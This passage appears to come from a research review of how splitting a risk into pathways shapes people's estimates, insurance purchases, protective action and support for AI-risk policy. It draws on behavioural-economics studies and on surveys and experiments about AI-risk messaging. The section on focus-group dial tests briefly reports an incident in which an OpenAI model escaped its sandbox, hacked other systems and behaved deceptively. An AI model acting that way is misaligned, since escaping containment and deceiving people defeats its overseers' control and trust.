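Models would still be convenient subjects for the experiment that the human surveys lack. A researcher can ask a model the packed question, clear its memory of the answer, then ask again with the pathways listed, and repeat this as many times as needed. People remember what they said a few minutes earlier, as Hill's search planners probably did. The results would be about models, though, and a separate study would have to test whether people's estimates move in the same way.

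## Does a split risk draw more money and protective action?

Splitting a risk into pathways can lead people to spend more money and take more protective action, because they often offer more to guard against a danger when the description names it. It can also have the opposite effect, because a long list can make each danger look small, and people tend to ignore very small dangers. Most of the evidence comes from insurance, vaccines and road safety.

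Fox argues in *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty* that protective action depends on whether people think of the danger at all, how probable they judge it, and how much weight they give that probability when they choose. A list of pathways could affect all three, so people who read one might pay more to reduce the risk even if their estimate of the total risk had not changed.

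### Paying more for less cover

In 1993 Eric Johnson, John Hershey, Jacqueline Meszaros and Howard Kunreuther published experiments in which people stated what they would pay for imaginary insurance policies. Some policies paid $100,000 if the buyer died on a flight to London, and others covered a stay in hospital. The experimenters varied the causes that each policy covered. Johnson (2004), in *Rediscovering Risk*, gives the average offers:

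| Policy | What it covered | Average offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight to London | Death from terrorism | $14.12 |
| Flight to London | Death from any cause | $12.13 |
| Hospital stay | Disease | $89.10 |
| Hospital stay | Accident | $69.55 |
| Hospital stay | Any reason | $41.53 |

A policy for any cause of death pays out whenever the terrorism policy would, and in other cases too, so it can't be worth less. But people offered 16% more for the terrorism policy. The gap was much wider for hospital stays, where people offered more than twice as much for cover for disease alone as for cover for any reason. The offers for disease and accident cover add up to $158.65, nearly four times the offer for any-reason cover.

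That sum is not quite a fair comparison, because someone who had just bought disease cover would have less money left for accident cover and less need of it. But this can't explain why people valued disease cover alone more than complete cover.

Fox reports another comparison from the same study that is closer to the unpacking experiments. People would pay more for a policy that covered hospital treatment for "any disease or accident" than for one that covered it "for any reason". The first policy can't cover more hospital stays than the second, and it covers fewer if a normal birth is neither a disease nor an accident. According to Fox, naming disease and accident helped people recall past hospital stays, and Johnson considers the results consistent with support theory. On this view, people would pay more because they judged a hospital stay more probable.

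Fear may also have raised the offers for terrorism cover. A price of $14.12 for $100,000 of cover would break even if about one passenger in 7,000 died in a terrorist attack on the flight. That is far above the real risk, so people were evidently not multiplying the payout by a realistic probability. Fox describes an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people disliked an electric shock about as much as losing $20, but would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1% chance of the shock as to avoid a 1% chance of the loss. The probabilities were the same, so the difference must have come from how people felt about the outcomes.

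The 1993 offers were hypothetical, and people may put little thought into the price of a policy they will never buy. However, professionals who price uncertain events make a similar mistake. Fox, Rogers and Tversky studied options traders, whose job includes valuing contracts that depend on future share prices. The traders priced simple gambles by multiplying each payoff by its probability. They seem to have priced bets on the closing prices of familiar stocks the same way, but their probabilities were subadditive, meaning that the probabilities of an event's parts added up to more than the probability of the whole. Their prices for the parts therefore also added up to more than their price for the whole.

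### When insurers named terrorism

The US market for terrorism insurance went through something like an unpacking in 2001. Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, explain that most commercial property policies before then covered "all perils", meaning any cause of damage that the policy did not exclude. Few insurers had thought of excluding terrorism, so firms were covered for it at almost no extra cost, even after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center caused $725 million of insured damage.

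The attacks of September 11, 2001 caused insured losses of around $40 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies, and firms that still wanted to be covered had to buy cover specifically for terrorism. Its price rose from almost nothing to a very high level, and firms bought far less of it.

This was not a clean test of wording, because the attacks were also new information about the risk. They also changed what insurers were willing to sell, whereas the 1993 experiments measured only what buyers would offer. But insurers' behaviour before the attacks shows what can happen to a danger that nobody has named. Kunreuther and Pauly write the chance of a claim as

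P = p_K + p_U

where p_K is the probability of a loss from causes the insurer has identified, and p_U is the probability of a loss from all the others. Insurers have data for the first term. They could have estimated the second from past losses with unlisted causes, but Kunreuther and Pauly know of no evidence that any did. Insurers charged very little for p_U and set aside no reserves for a rare, enormous loss. A residual category can therefore be part of a contract and still attract no preparation.

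Fox describes a specific forecast that prompted people to buy protection. The New Madrid fault in the central United States produced a huge earthquake in 1812, but by the late 1980s local people probably gave the danger little thought. In November 1989 a Memphis newspaper reported that Iben Browning, a climatologist, expected an earthquake there on or around December 3, 1990. Although the article also quoted earthquake experts who discredited the forecast, sales of earthquake insurance rose steeply, many people planned to leave, and the region held many emergency drills. Fox suggests that these could be rational responses to an irrational fear, since the fault was dangerous whether or not Browning was right about the date.

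### Different choices from the same probabilities

People can also respond to a split when they know the exact probabilities and learn nothing from the longer description. In *Testing for Juxtaposition and Event-Splitting Effects* (1993), Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people were more likely to choose a gamble when its winning event was shown in two parts. To illustrate, suppose a gamble pays £10 if someone draws a ball numbered 1 to 20 from a bag of 100. It can also be described as paying £10 for balls 1 to 10 and £10 for balls 11 to 20, with the same 20% chance of winning.

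Steven Humphrey (1995) found more of these *event-splitting effects* in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?* Economists had attributed some puzzling choices to people's wish to avoid regret, but some of the supporting tests had also changed how finely the events were divided. Humphrey's results suggested that this division caused much of the effect attributed to regret.

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, offers a possible explanation. In this theory, people act as though small probabilities were larger than they are. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for losses imply that people treat a 5% chance roughly like an 11% chance, and a 10% chance like a 17% chance. If someone weighs two 5% pathways to the same catastrophe one at a time, the weights add up to about 22%, compared with 17% for a single 10% risk. That person could pay more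 to remove the two pathways even while knowing that their probabilities add up to 10%.

This explanation works only for the original version of the theory. In the 1992 version, people first combine the chances of equally bad outcomes, so the two pathways would count as a single 10% risk with a weight of 17%. Event-splitting effects are therefore evidence against the 1992 version, at least for choices that people make quickly. A simpler explanation is that people count the ways to win and give too little attention to how likely each one is.

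These gambles offered modest winnings at stated odds, so they are better evidence that the length of a list can influence choices than of how large that influence would be.

### Is the whole worth less than its parts?

Surveys that economists use to value things nobody sells, such as clean lakes or emergency services, showed a similar pattern in the 1990s. In *Valuing Public Goods* (1992), Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked residents of the Vancouver area what they would pay for improvements. Some considered a broad package of environmental services, others only the disaster preparation within that package, and others only the rescue equipment and trained staff within disaster preparation.

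People offered broadly similar amounts for the large package and for individual parts of it. But those who first named a sum for the whole package and then divided it assigned far less to rescue equipment than people who were asked only about the equipment. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were largely paying for the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which a small cause can provide about as well as a large one. Economists call it *part-whole bias* when separate offers for the parts add up to more than the offer for the whole.

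Some economists objected that the pattern need not be a bias. Suppose someone would give $30 to stop terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen, and $30 if asked separately to keep AI systems under human control, but only $40 for both. They may have a limited amount to give, or the second protection may seem less urgent once they have the first. Ordinary economic theory allows for both reasons and doesn't require the separate offers to add up to the offer for the whole. The economist V. Kerry Smith also criticised the Vancouver questions as vague. If people did not know exactly what they would get, their answers are weak evidence of how they value different quantities of it.

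Ian Bateman and colleagues (1997) addressed these objections in *Does Part-Whole Bias Exist?* Participants could use real money to buy vouchers for parts of a restaurant meal. They knew what they were buying, got no moral satisfaction from it, and had a reason to answer truthfully. The design also accounted for limited income and for the possibility that one part of the meal made the other less valuable. Participants still valued the parts, added together, more than the whole meal.

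That result makes it hard to dismiss part-whole bias as a flaw of hypothetical surveys. But a restaurant meal is a familiar good, so the size of the effect there is weak evidence of what people would pay to prevent a disaster. The economists' objection also still matters in practice. Someone who gives to three separate appeals about AI pathways may value the third gift less, and adding up what three different people offered would miss this.

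### Removing one pathway completely

Splitting a risk can also change how people see the protection on offer. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, asked college students about vaccination against a disease that would strike 20% of the population. One questionnaire described a vaccine that protected half of the people who took it. The other described two strains, each expected to strike 10% of the population, and a vaccine that protected completely against one strain but not at all against the other.

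Both vaccines reduce a person's risk from 20% to 10%, but 57% of the students who read about two strains said they would get vaccinated, compared with 40% of those who read about one disease. Tversky and Kahneman call this the *pseudocertainty effect*. People value eliminating a risk more than reducing it, and splitting the disease into strains let the vaccine eliminate the risk from one strain.

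The same change in wording could favour narrow AI programmes. Suppose the total risk is 10%, of which biological attacks account for 2 percentage points. A programme that halves the risk from every pathway removes 5 points, while one that stops biological attacks completely removes only 2. The biological programme may still attract more support if its description mentions only biological attacks, because it then appears to solve the whole problem.

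Naming a pathway also gives people a total against which to compare a measure. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which people valued new airport safety equipment. One group learned that it would save 150 lives. Other groups learned that it would save some percentage of 150 lives, and those told 98% valued it more than the group told that it would save all 150. The number 150 is hard to judge alone, whereas 98% is obviously close to perfect. Each group saw only its own version, and few people would be likely to prefer saving 147 lives to saving 150 if they saw both.

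People don't always value partial protection so highly. Johnson suspects that car insurance valid only on odd-numbered days would be worth much less than half as much as full insurance. Kunreuther and Pauly likewise argue that buyers value all-perils policies because they know almost everything is covered. The partial policies that people valued highly in the experiments covered something they already see as a danger in its own right, such as terrorism or disease. Insurance for odd-numbered days covers only half of a danger, and the buyer can easily picture accidents on the other days.

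### Risks too small to bother with

People often do nothing about a danger if they think it is unlikely enough. *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) describes interviews with 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas of the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone areas of California. Many had little idea how likely a disaster was or what insurance would cost. Government subsidies had made flood insurance cheap, but few people bought it voluntarily. Hopes of federal aid don't fully explain this, since a surprising number of the uninsured expected none.

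Laboratory experiments found the same reluctance. Participants preferred to insure against likely, small losses and tended to reject cover for rare, large ones. Standard economics predicts the opposite, since insurance is most useful against losses that a person could not otherwise bear. In one experiment, participants spent five hours managing an imaginary farm, choosing crops, fertilisers and insurance, and were paid according to how well the farm did. Theil's *To Insure or not to Insure?* reports that later studies found a somewhat weaker preference for covering likely, small losses, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

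Ignoring small risks can be sensible. Fox cites estimates that the average American has a 1 in 3,000 chance each year of being injured by their own clothing, and worrying about every danger of that size would leave little time for anything else. Kunreuther and Slovic describe people as having a "finite reservoir of concern". Ignoring a small risk becomes a problem when the possible loss is catastrophic. Kunreuther and colleagues report that before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, chemical firms considered such an accident too unlikely to deserve attention.

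*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large sums of money and very small probabilities of loss, in which many participants would pay nothing for insurance while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. An average would not reveal these two groups. A change of wording that moved a few people from paying nothing to paying a lot could raise the average considerably without affecting anyone else.

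Prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities, does not easily explain this division. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows that under the usual formulas, people would insure fully against any sufficiently improbable loss, even at an unfair price. But people seem to overweight small probabilities and ignore extremely small ones. Splitting a risk might therefore increase its total weight until the parts become so small that people ignore them.

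Kunreuther and Pauly describe the cut-off as a threshold, p*, below which a person gives a risk no thought. An invented example shows how this could affect lists of AI pathways. A reader's threshold is 1%, and the list raises their judgement of the total from 4% to 6%:

| What the reader considers | Judged probability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "An AI catastrophe" | 4% | Acts |
| Three pathways, one at a time | 2% each | Acts on all three |
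| Ten pathways, one at a time | 0.6% each | Ignores all ten |
| Ten pathways and their total | 6% | Acts |

A reader who sees ten pathways one at a time believes the total risk is higher than before but does nothing about it. The unpacking effect can therefore raise a person's estimate of the risk while the threshold keeps that same person from acting.

The threshold probably matters less when people are unsure of the odds. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, some participants knew the exact probability of loss and others were given only an ambiguous one. When the odds were ambiguous, fewer people offered nothing, and those who did offer money offered more. The probabilities of AI pathways are very ambiguous, so readers may be less willing to dismiss a 0.6% AI pathway than a 0.6% chance of a flood calculated by an engineer. An official table that gives each pathway a small,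 precise-looking number might remove some of that caution.

### One trip or fifty years of driving

A risk can be split over time in much the same way as it can be split by cause. A driver's lifetime risk of a crash is the chance of a crash on at least one trip. Drivers decide whether to wear a seat belt one trip at a time, and in the 1980s fewer than 20% of American motorists wore one, despite expensive advertising campaigns.

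Slovic and colleagues suspected that the chance of harm on a single trip was too small for drivers to take seriously. About one in every 3.5 million trips a person took ended in a fatal accident, and about one in every 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years, or roughly 40,000 trips, the chance of dying rises to about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury to 33%. In their 1978 laboratory experiments, people prompted to think about the lifetime risk responded more favourably to seat belts and airbags than people who thought about each trip.

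The drivers' risk was the same in both descriptions, so this result shows a drawback of dividing a risk too finely. It is less clear that the lifetime figures led people to wear seat belts. Slovic and colleagues cite later studies suggesting that television and radio messages about lifetime risk could increase seat belt use. Johnson thinks the idea had little influence on behaviour and that changes in the law eventually increased seat belt use. The laboratory result is therefore stronger evidence about attitudes than about behaviour.

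The same approach works for floods. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 22% chance of flooding at least once in 25 years. (Kunreuther and colleagues round this to 1 in 4, which is also the sum of the 25 yearly chances. The correct figure is a little lower because some houses flood more than once.) An article from Chicago Booth describes a flood in which residents had declined to pay modest insurance premiums because the annual risk was below 1%, and the federal government spent $1.2 billion on disaster assistance.

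Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested longer periods in six experiments with high stakes and real payments. Combining many small risks into one longer period again made people more willing to protect themselves. The effect was the same size whether people read the odds or learned about the risk by making decisions and seeing the results. Such experience usually makes rare dangers seem smaller, because most years pass without a flood. But the benefit weakened as the period grew, because people became less sensitive to the size of the combined probability.

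This suggests that stating AI risk as a yearly probability could prompt less action than stating the same risk over 25 years. A legislator who would find a 22% chance of catastrophe over 25 years alarming may find a 1% annual chance tolerable. The 22% is the chance that the first catastrophe happens within that period, so the calculation also applies to catastrophes that can't happen twice.

### What officials do with numbers

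Officials might respond differently from homeowners, since weighing risks is part of their work. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) tested national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Participants read about proposed actions with uncertain results. Some received the chances as numbers and others in words.

In the experiments, officials who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. Critics had long feared that precise figures would instead make officials too confident and too ready to act. However, having to give their own probability estimates as numbers made officials more overconfident, especially those whose estimates were worst.

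The researchers did not split any risk into pathways, so this evidence is indirect. It suggests that putting a number beside each AI pathway could make officials cautious, but the effect of that caution depends on which action they think is risky. They might delay a company's release of a dangerous system, or they might delay costly safeguards and commission another study. Officials who fill in the numbers themselves may also trust the result too much, and this could happen with each pathway in the table.

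### When a split should raise or lower action

A split is most likely to increase action when it lists a few familiar, frightening pathways. In the surveys that Slovic and colleagues describe, people wanted stricter regulation of technologies that evoked more dread, and experts' estimates of annual deaths predicted these wishes poorly. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that strong emotion can make people neglect probability altogether and exaggerate the benefit of precautions. If so, a vivid pathway such as an engineered pandemic could attract money even when its probability is below the level at which people would normally act.

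A long list of technical pathways, each with its own small percentage, is more likely to reduce action. This should happen mainly when readers decide about each pathway separately and nobody gives them the total. Splitting each percentage by year would reduce action further. A chain of steps may also reduce action if people multiply the probabilities of the steps and get a result below their threshold for acting.

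The effect of splitting the risk also depends on which programmes people are asked to fund. Part-whole bias suggests that the public may give more in total to separate organisations that each work to block one pathway than to one organisation working on all of them. Listing the pathways could make a single programme that halves the risk from every pathway less attractive, because it leaves each danger partly in place. The same list could make a programme that removes one pathway completely more attractive, even if it prevents fewer catastrophes than the programme that halves them all.

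These effects should weaken when the same person compares the whole with a part, because few travellers would knowingly pay more for insurance against death from terrorism alone than for insurance against death from any cause. A legislator considering both a broad AI safety bill and a narrow one can more easily notice the difference than a voter who hears about only one.

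## What have experiments on AI risk messages found?

Experiments on AI risk messages have found that short texts can make people more worried about AI, though often only slightly. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read about either a single AI catastrophe or the same catastrophe divided into pathways, and then compared what the two groups would pay to reduce the risk or which policies they would support. The existing studies make one danger more specific, describe it more vividly, or replace one topic with another.

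### Splitting, specificity and vividness

These three changes are easy to confuse because each adds detail to a message. Suppose the original wording is "AI causes a disaster that kills more than a million people by 2050".

| Change | New wording | What a consistent judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "AI causes such a disaster through an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack, loss of control, or in any other way" | Keeps the same probability |
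| More specific | "Terrorists use AI to engineer a pandemic that kills more than a million people by 2050" | Gives a lower probability, because the event is narrower |
| More vivid | The terrorist wording, plus the story of a nurse who falls ill in the first week | Gives the same probability as for the terrorist wording, if the nurse is only an illustration |

A campaign video can easily do all three at once, so if it raises concern, the result doesn't show whether a plain list of pathways would have raised it too.

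The studies also use different measures, which don't always change together. In some, participants estimate a probability. In others, they rate their concern, and in a few they judge which message would make people act.

### One argument at a time

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. People estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated it, and estimated the probability again.

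This design mostly tests the effect of adding one specific reason for worry, and no participant saw a list of pathways. But the repeated question helps show whether people raised their estimate of the whole risk.

In the main round of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer twice, 20% (about 100) gave a higher answer the second time, and 15% (about 75) gave a lower one. A gap that large between the last two groups would arise by chance about one time in fifteen. The average answer rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24%, and the starting median was 11%.

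One of the eleven arguments was a control. It was presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three worst at raising people's estimates, yet among the three rated most compelling. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that the control is a perfectly good argument about music, so people could rate it highly without finding it frightening. How compelling people find a message is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes their beliefs.

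The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile kind of agent came next. This ranking is rough because there were only about 45 people per argument. The argument from expert opinion ranked last. It included the experts' estimate of a roughly 5% probability of extinction, and one commenter suggested that this number lowered the estimates of people who had started higher.

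Counterarguments seem to have affected estimates more than the arguments did. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The first round's sample of 40 was tiny, but support theory also predicts lower estimates when a question names reasons to feel safe.

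People also gave substantially lower starting estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider. The buttons included "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. This is probably a case of partition dependence, so an experiment on pathways has to use the same answer format for every group.

### Warnings and incidents

A real incident may persuade people more than a warning from someone important. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions while listening to a script.

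The first round used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details came out of an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and behaved deceptively. The new script replaced the warnings with this story, and Engagious saw a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not already heard of the incident.

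The comparison was not randomised. Different groups heard the two scripts some weeks apart, and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script. Still, the result is consistent with the AI Impacts poll, in which expert opinion did poorly. Some of the increase was probably sensible learning, since an actual escape is more direct evidence about loss of control than a chief executive's opinion is.

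Participants in the first round supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If this holds more widely, messages that make catastrophe seem more likely may add little support for such policies, because people already back them for other reasons.

Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. This looks a little like an unpacking effect for remedies, although Engagious attributes it to mistrust of bureaucracy.

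### Victims, statistics and style

The clearest test of vividness is a study that Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis, summarised in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Its 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, rated their concern before and after reading one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that gave the scale of the problem in statistics.

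Every story raised concern, and the stories about victims raised it significantly more, though the summary doesn't give the size of the difference. Participants also rated the victim stories as more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference in concern. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that victim stories raised more concern, because the researchers randomly assigned the stories but only measured vividness.

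A story about one victim also differs from a statistic in more than vividness. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), who studied why people respond more strongly to identifiable victims, warned that identifiable and statistical victims differ in several ways at once, any of which could explain the response. In Ward's study, for instance, the victim stories were also more specific. Harm to one person from a chatbot is a much smaller event than all the harm chatbots do, yet it produced more concern.

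The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. The other stories came from news reports, but this one described an invented future event, so people can respond strongly to a danger that has not happened yet. It described one death, though, and a LessWrong reader doubted that the lesson carries over to extinction, where specific detail seemed to him to backfire. Nobody has tested this directly, but it is plausible, since people who find one detail silly may dismiss the whole risk.

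Style alone seems to matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited the same articles into two versions, one that described AI in human terms ("how they think") and one that did not. They compared the views of 718 Americans before and after reading. On nearly every question, including whether humans might lose control of AI, the combined results suggested that the wording made little or no difference. Participants read the articles in a single session, and repeated exposure could have a larger effect.

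### Extinction as a campaign theme

Campaigners who want people to act may do better with almost any theme other than extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk.

The study used *maximum difference scaling*, in which people choose between messages instead of rating each one. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to do something like sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw every message about three times on average.

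Messages about jobs scored highest on average, closely followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score and ranked last or second to last in most population groups, but they ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than messages about existential risk, even though such weapons are only one of the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Similarly, travellers offered to pay more for insurance against death from terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause. However, the messages differed in other ways, and someone can fear a weapon of mass destruction without thinking about extinction. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly worded message could shift its average, as happened with mental health.

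The method only ranks messages against one another. It doesn't show how many people any message would persuade to sign a petition, because every group saw a message and participants had no petition to sign. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their worries with political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. They also discuss a case that seems to contradict it, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which influenced opinion on nuclear weapons by showing a nuclear war. They attribute the film's influence to viewers already knowing the pictures of Hiroshima. This fits what Engagious saw after the Hugging Face incident, which gave participants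 a real example of a danger they had treated as speculation.

### Why people reject the comparison with nuclear war

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an early survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted the reasons of those who disagreed in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*:

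| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

(Some people gave more than one reason.)

Many of those who put other priorities first objected to the comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others thought it unfair to put AI on the same scale as major world crises, or said that war and pandemics were more realistic and more urgent. Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons could provoke a backlash, but does not claim that they do. People who deny that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war may still think it is very dangerous.

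Several answers suggest that people were picturing only one pathway. Some respondents wrote that AI will always do what its programmers tell it, or that someone could switch off the computer. These objections apply to loss of control but not to deliberate misuse, in which the AI does exactly what a malicious person wants. One respondent thought the extinction risk was overblown but saw much more danger in governments using AI against their own people. A list of pathways might have changed some of these answers. This is probably the best reason in the AI surveys to expect that splitting the risk could inform people as well as alarm them.

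The list might also have given sceptics more to reject. These answers are from 2023, so the share who thought AI was not yet a threat (21.6%) might well be smaller today.

### Does one danger push out another?

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

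Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. Depending on the group, all five were about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups differed more in content than in tone.

The existential headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, they rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

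The experiments found no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms. In the first, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third, this difference disappeared, and respondents in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

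The *finite pool of worry* is the idea that people have only a limited amount of worry to share out, so a long list of pathways could leave less concern for each one. The experiments found little sign of that, at least in the few minutes after reading. This result can't be applied to budgets, though, because money has to add up to a fixed total and ratings don't.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development and measured support for AI policies. Their article reports only the ratings, but the data are public, so another researcher could check whether the existential headlines led more people to sign.

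Hou and colleagues also tested a stronger message. Outside their main groups, 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society much less favourably. The data were more than 100,000 times as likely if their views had changed as if they had not, a ratio called the *Bayes factor*. The readers were also less confident that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37.

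The packet's effect on fears of losing control of AI was inconclusive, perhaps partly because the researchers asked different questions on that topic before and after. They did this to avoid repetition, but they always asked the same set first, so a difference between the two sets could hide a real change or create a false one. The same problem weakens the result about safety testing, but not the result about society, which used the same question both times.

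### An evening at Harvard

The largest reported shift in probability came from a public event. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI threatens human extinction. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin themselves wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

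About 180 people came, and 89 answered identical surveys before and after. The mean answer rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median moved up one 20-point range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Twenty-nine people raised their answers, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
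|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One further person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

Learning could explain this pattern, since newcomers had the most to learn, but so could newcomers being easier to sway. People reported their familiarity only in the second survey, so the event may have changed how they described their earlier knowledge. Only two of the ten experts changed their minds, which is too few to show that experts generally shift downward.

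There was no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice, or of wanting to agree with a speaker who had just spent an hour making his case. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to agree but doesn't remove it. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% agreed before the talk that AI extinction risk should be a global priority.

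The talk mixed specific scenarios, general arguments and replies to objections, so the study can't show which of these changed people's judgements. It is better evidence that an hour of discussion can change stated probabilities than it is for any claim about pathways.

### The missing experiment

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) has the closest design to the one needed. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios about an invented AI tool, two for each of 12 kinds of failure. Each participant saw one scenario at random, which described either the tool's use alone or both its use and the failure. Those who saw only the use had to think of something that could go wrong and say how likely it was. This compares an unnamed danger with a named one, but the failures are everyday ones and each scenario names only one. The survey ends by asking who should deal with the harm, not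 what people would give up to prevent it.

An experiment on AI catastrophe could randomly assign people to five groups, with the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline for all of them:

| Group | What people read and answer | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Packed | One event, one probability | Baseline |
| Packed and longer | The same event with extra text that names no pathway, one probability | Shows whether length alone matters |
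| Complete list | The pathways and "any other way", one probability | Shows the unpacking effect |
| Separate judgements | A probability for each pathway and for "any other way", then one for the whole | Shows whether the parts add up to more than the whole |
| One pathway | A single pathway in detail, one probability | Separates specificity from splitting |

Since weak or similar examples can lower an estimate, the researchers should vary the list of pathways. They could draw four pathways at random from a set of eight for each person and leave the other four to "any other way". Every version would then describe the same event, and the results would show which pathways raise or lower the estimate when named. All groups need the same answer format, or a random half of each group could answer in the form "1 in X".

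Afterwards, everyone would face the same choices about whether to act. They might receive a $10 bonus and decide how much to give to an organisation that works on every pathway. The organisation's description should be identical for all groups, because people value a programme more when it seems to remove one danger completely. Participants could also vote on a bill with a stated downside, such as a safety test that delays each new AI system by a year. The downside matters because the Engagious participants supported all six policies they heard about, and groups can't differ much on a question that nearly everyone answers "yes".

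About a week later, the researchers would ask everyone the packed question again, to separate learning from inconsistency. The delay makes people less likely to repeat a number they have just given.

If 30% of the packed group donated and the list raised this to 35%, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group, or 7,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments. A smaller version with AI researchers would also be worth running, since a rise in their estimates would be harder to explain as learning.

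## How does the list of pathways shape how funders divide a budget?

People who divide money among a list of headings tend to make the shares too equal, so splitting one danger into several headings can raise its share of a budget even if nobody's priorities have changed. Most of the evidence comes from small allocation tasks, pension savings and company budgets. In two experiments, people asked to divide $100 million among three threats to human survival also made the shares too equal.

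### Moving money by relabelling

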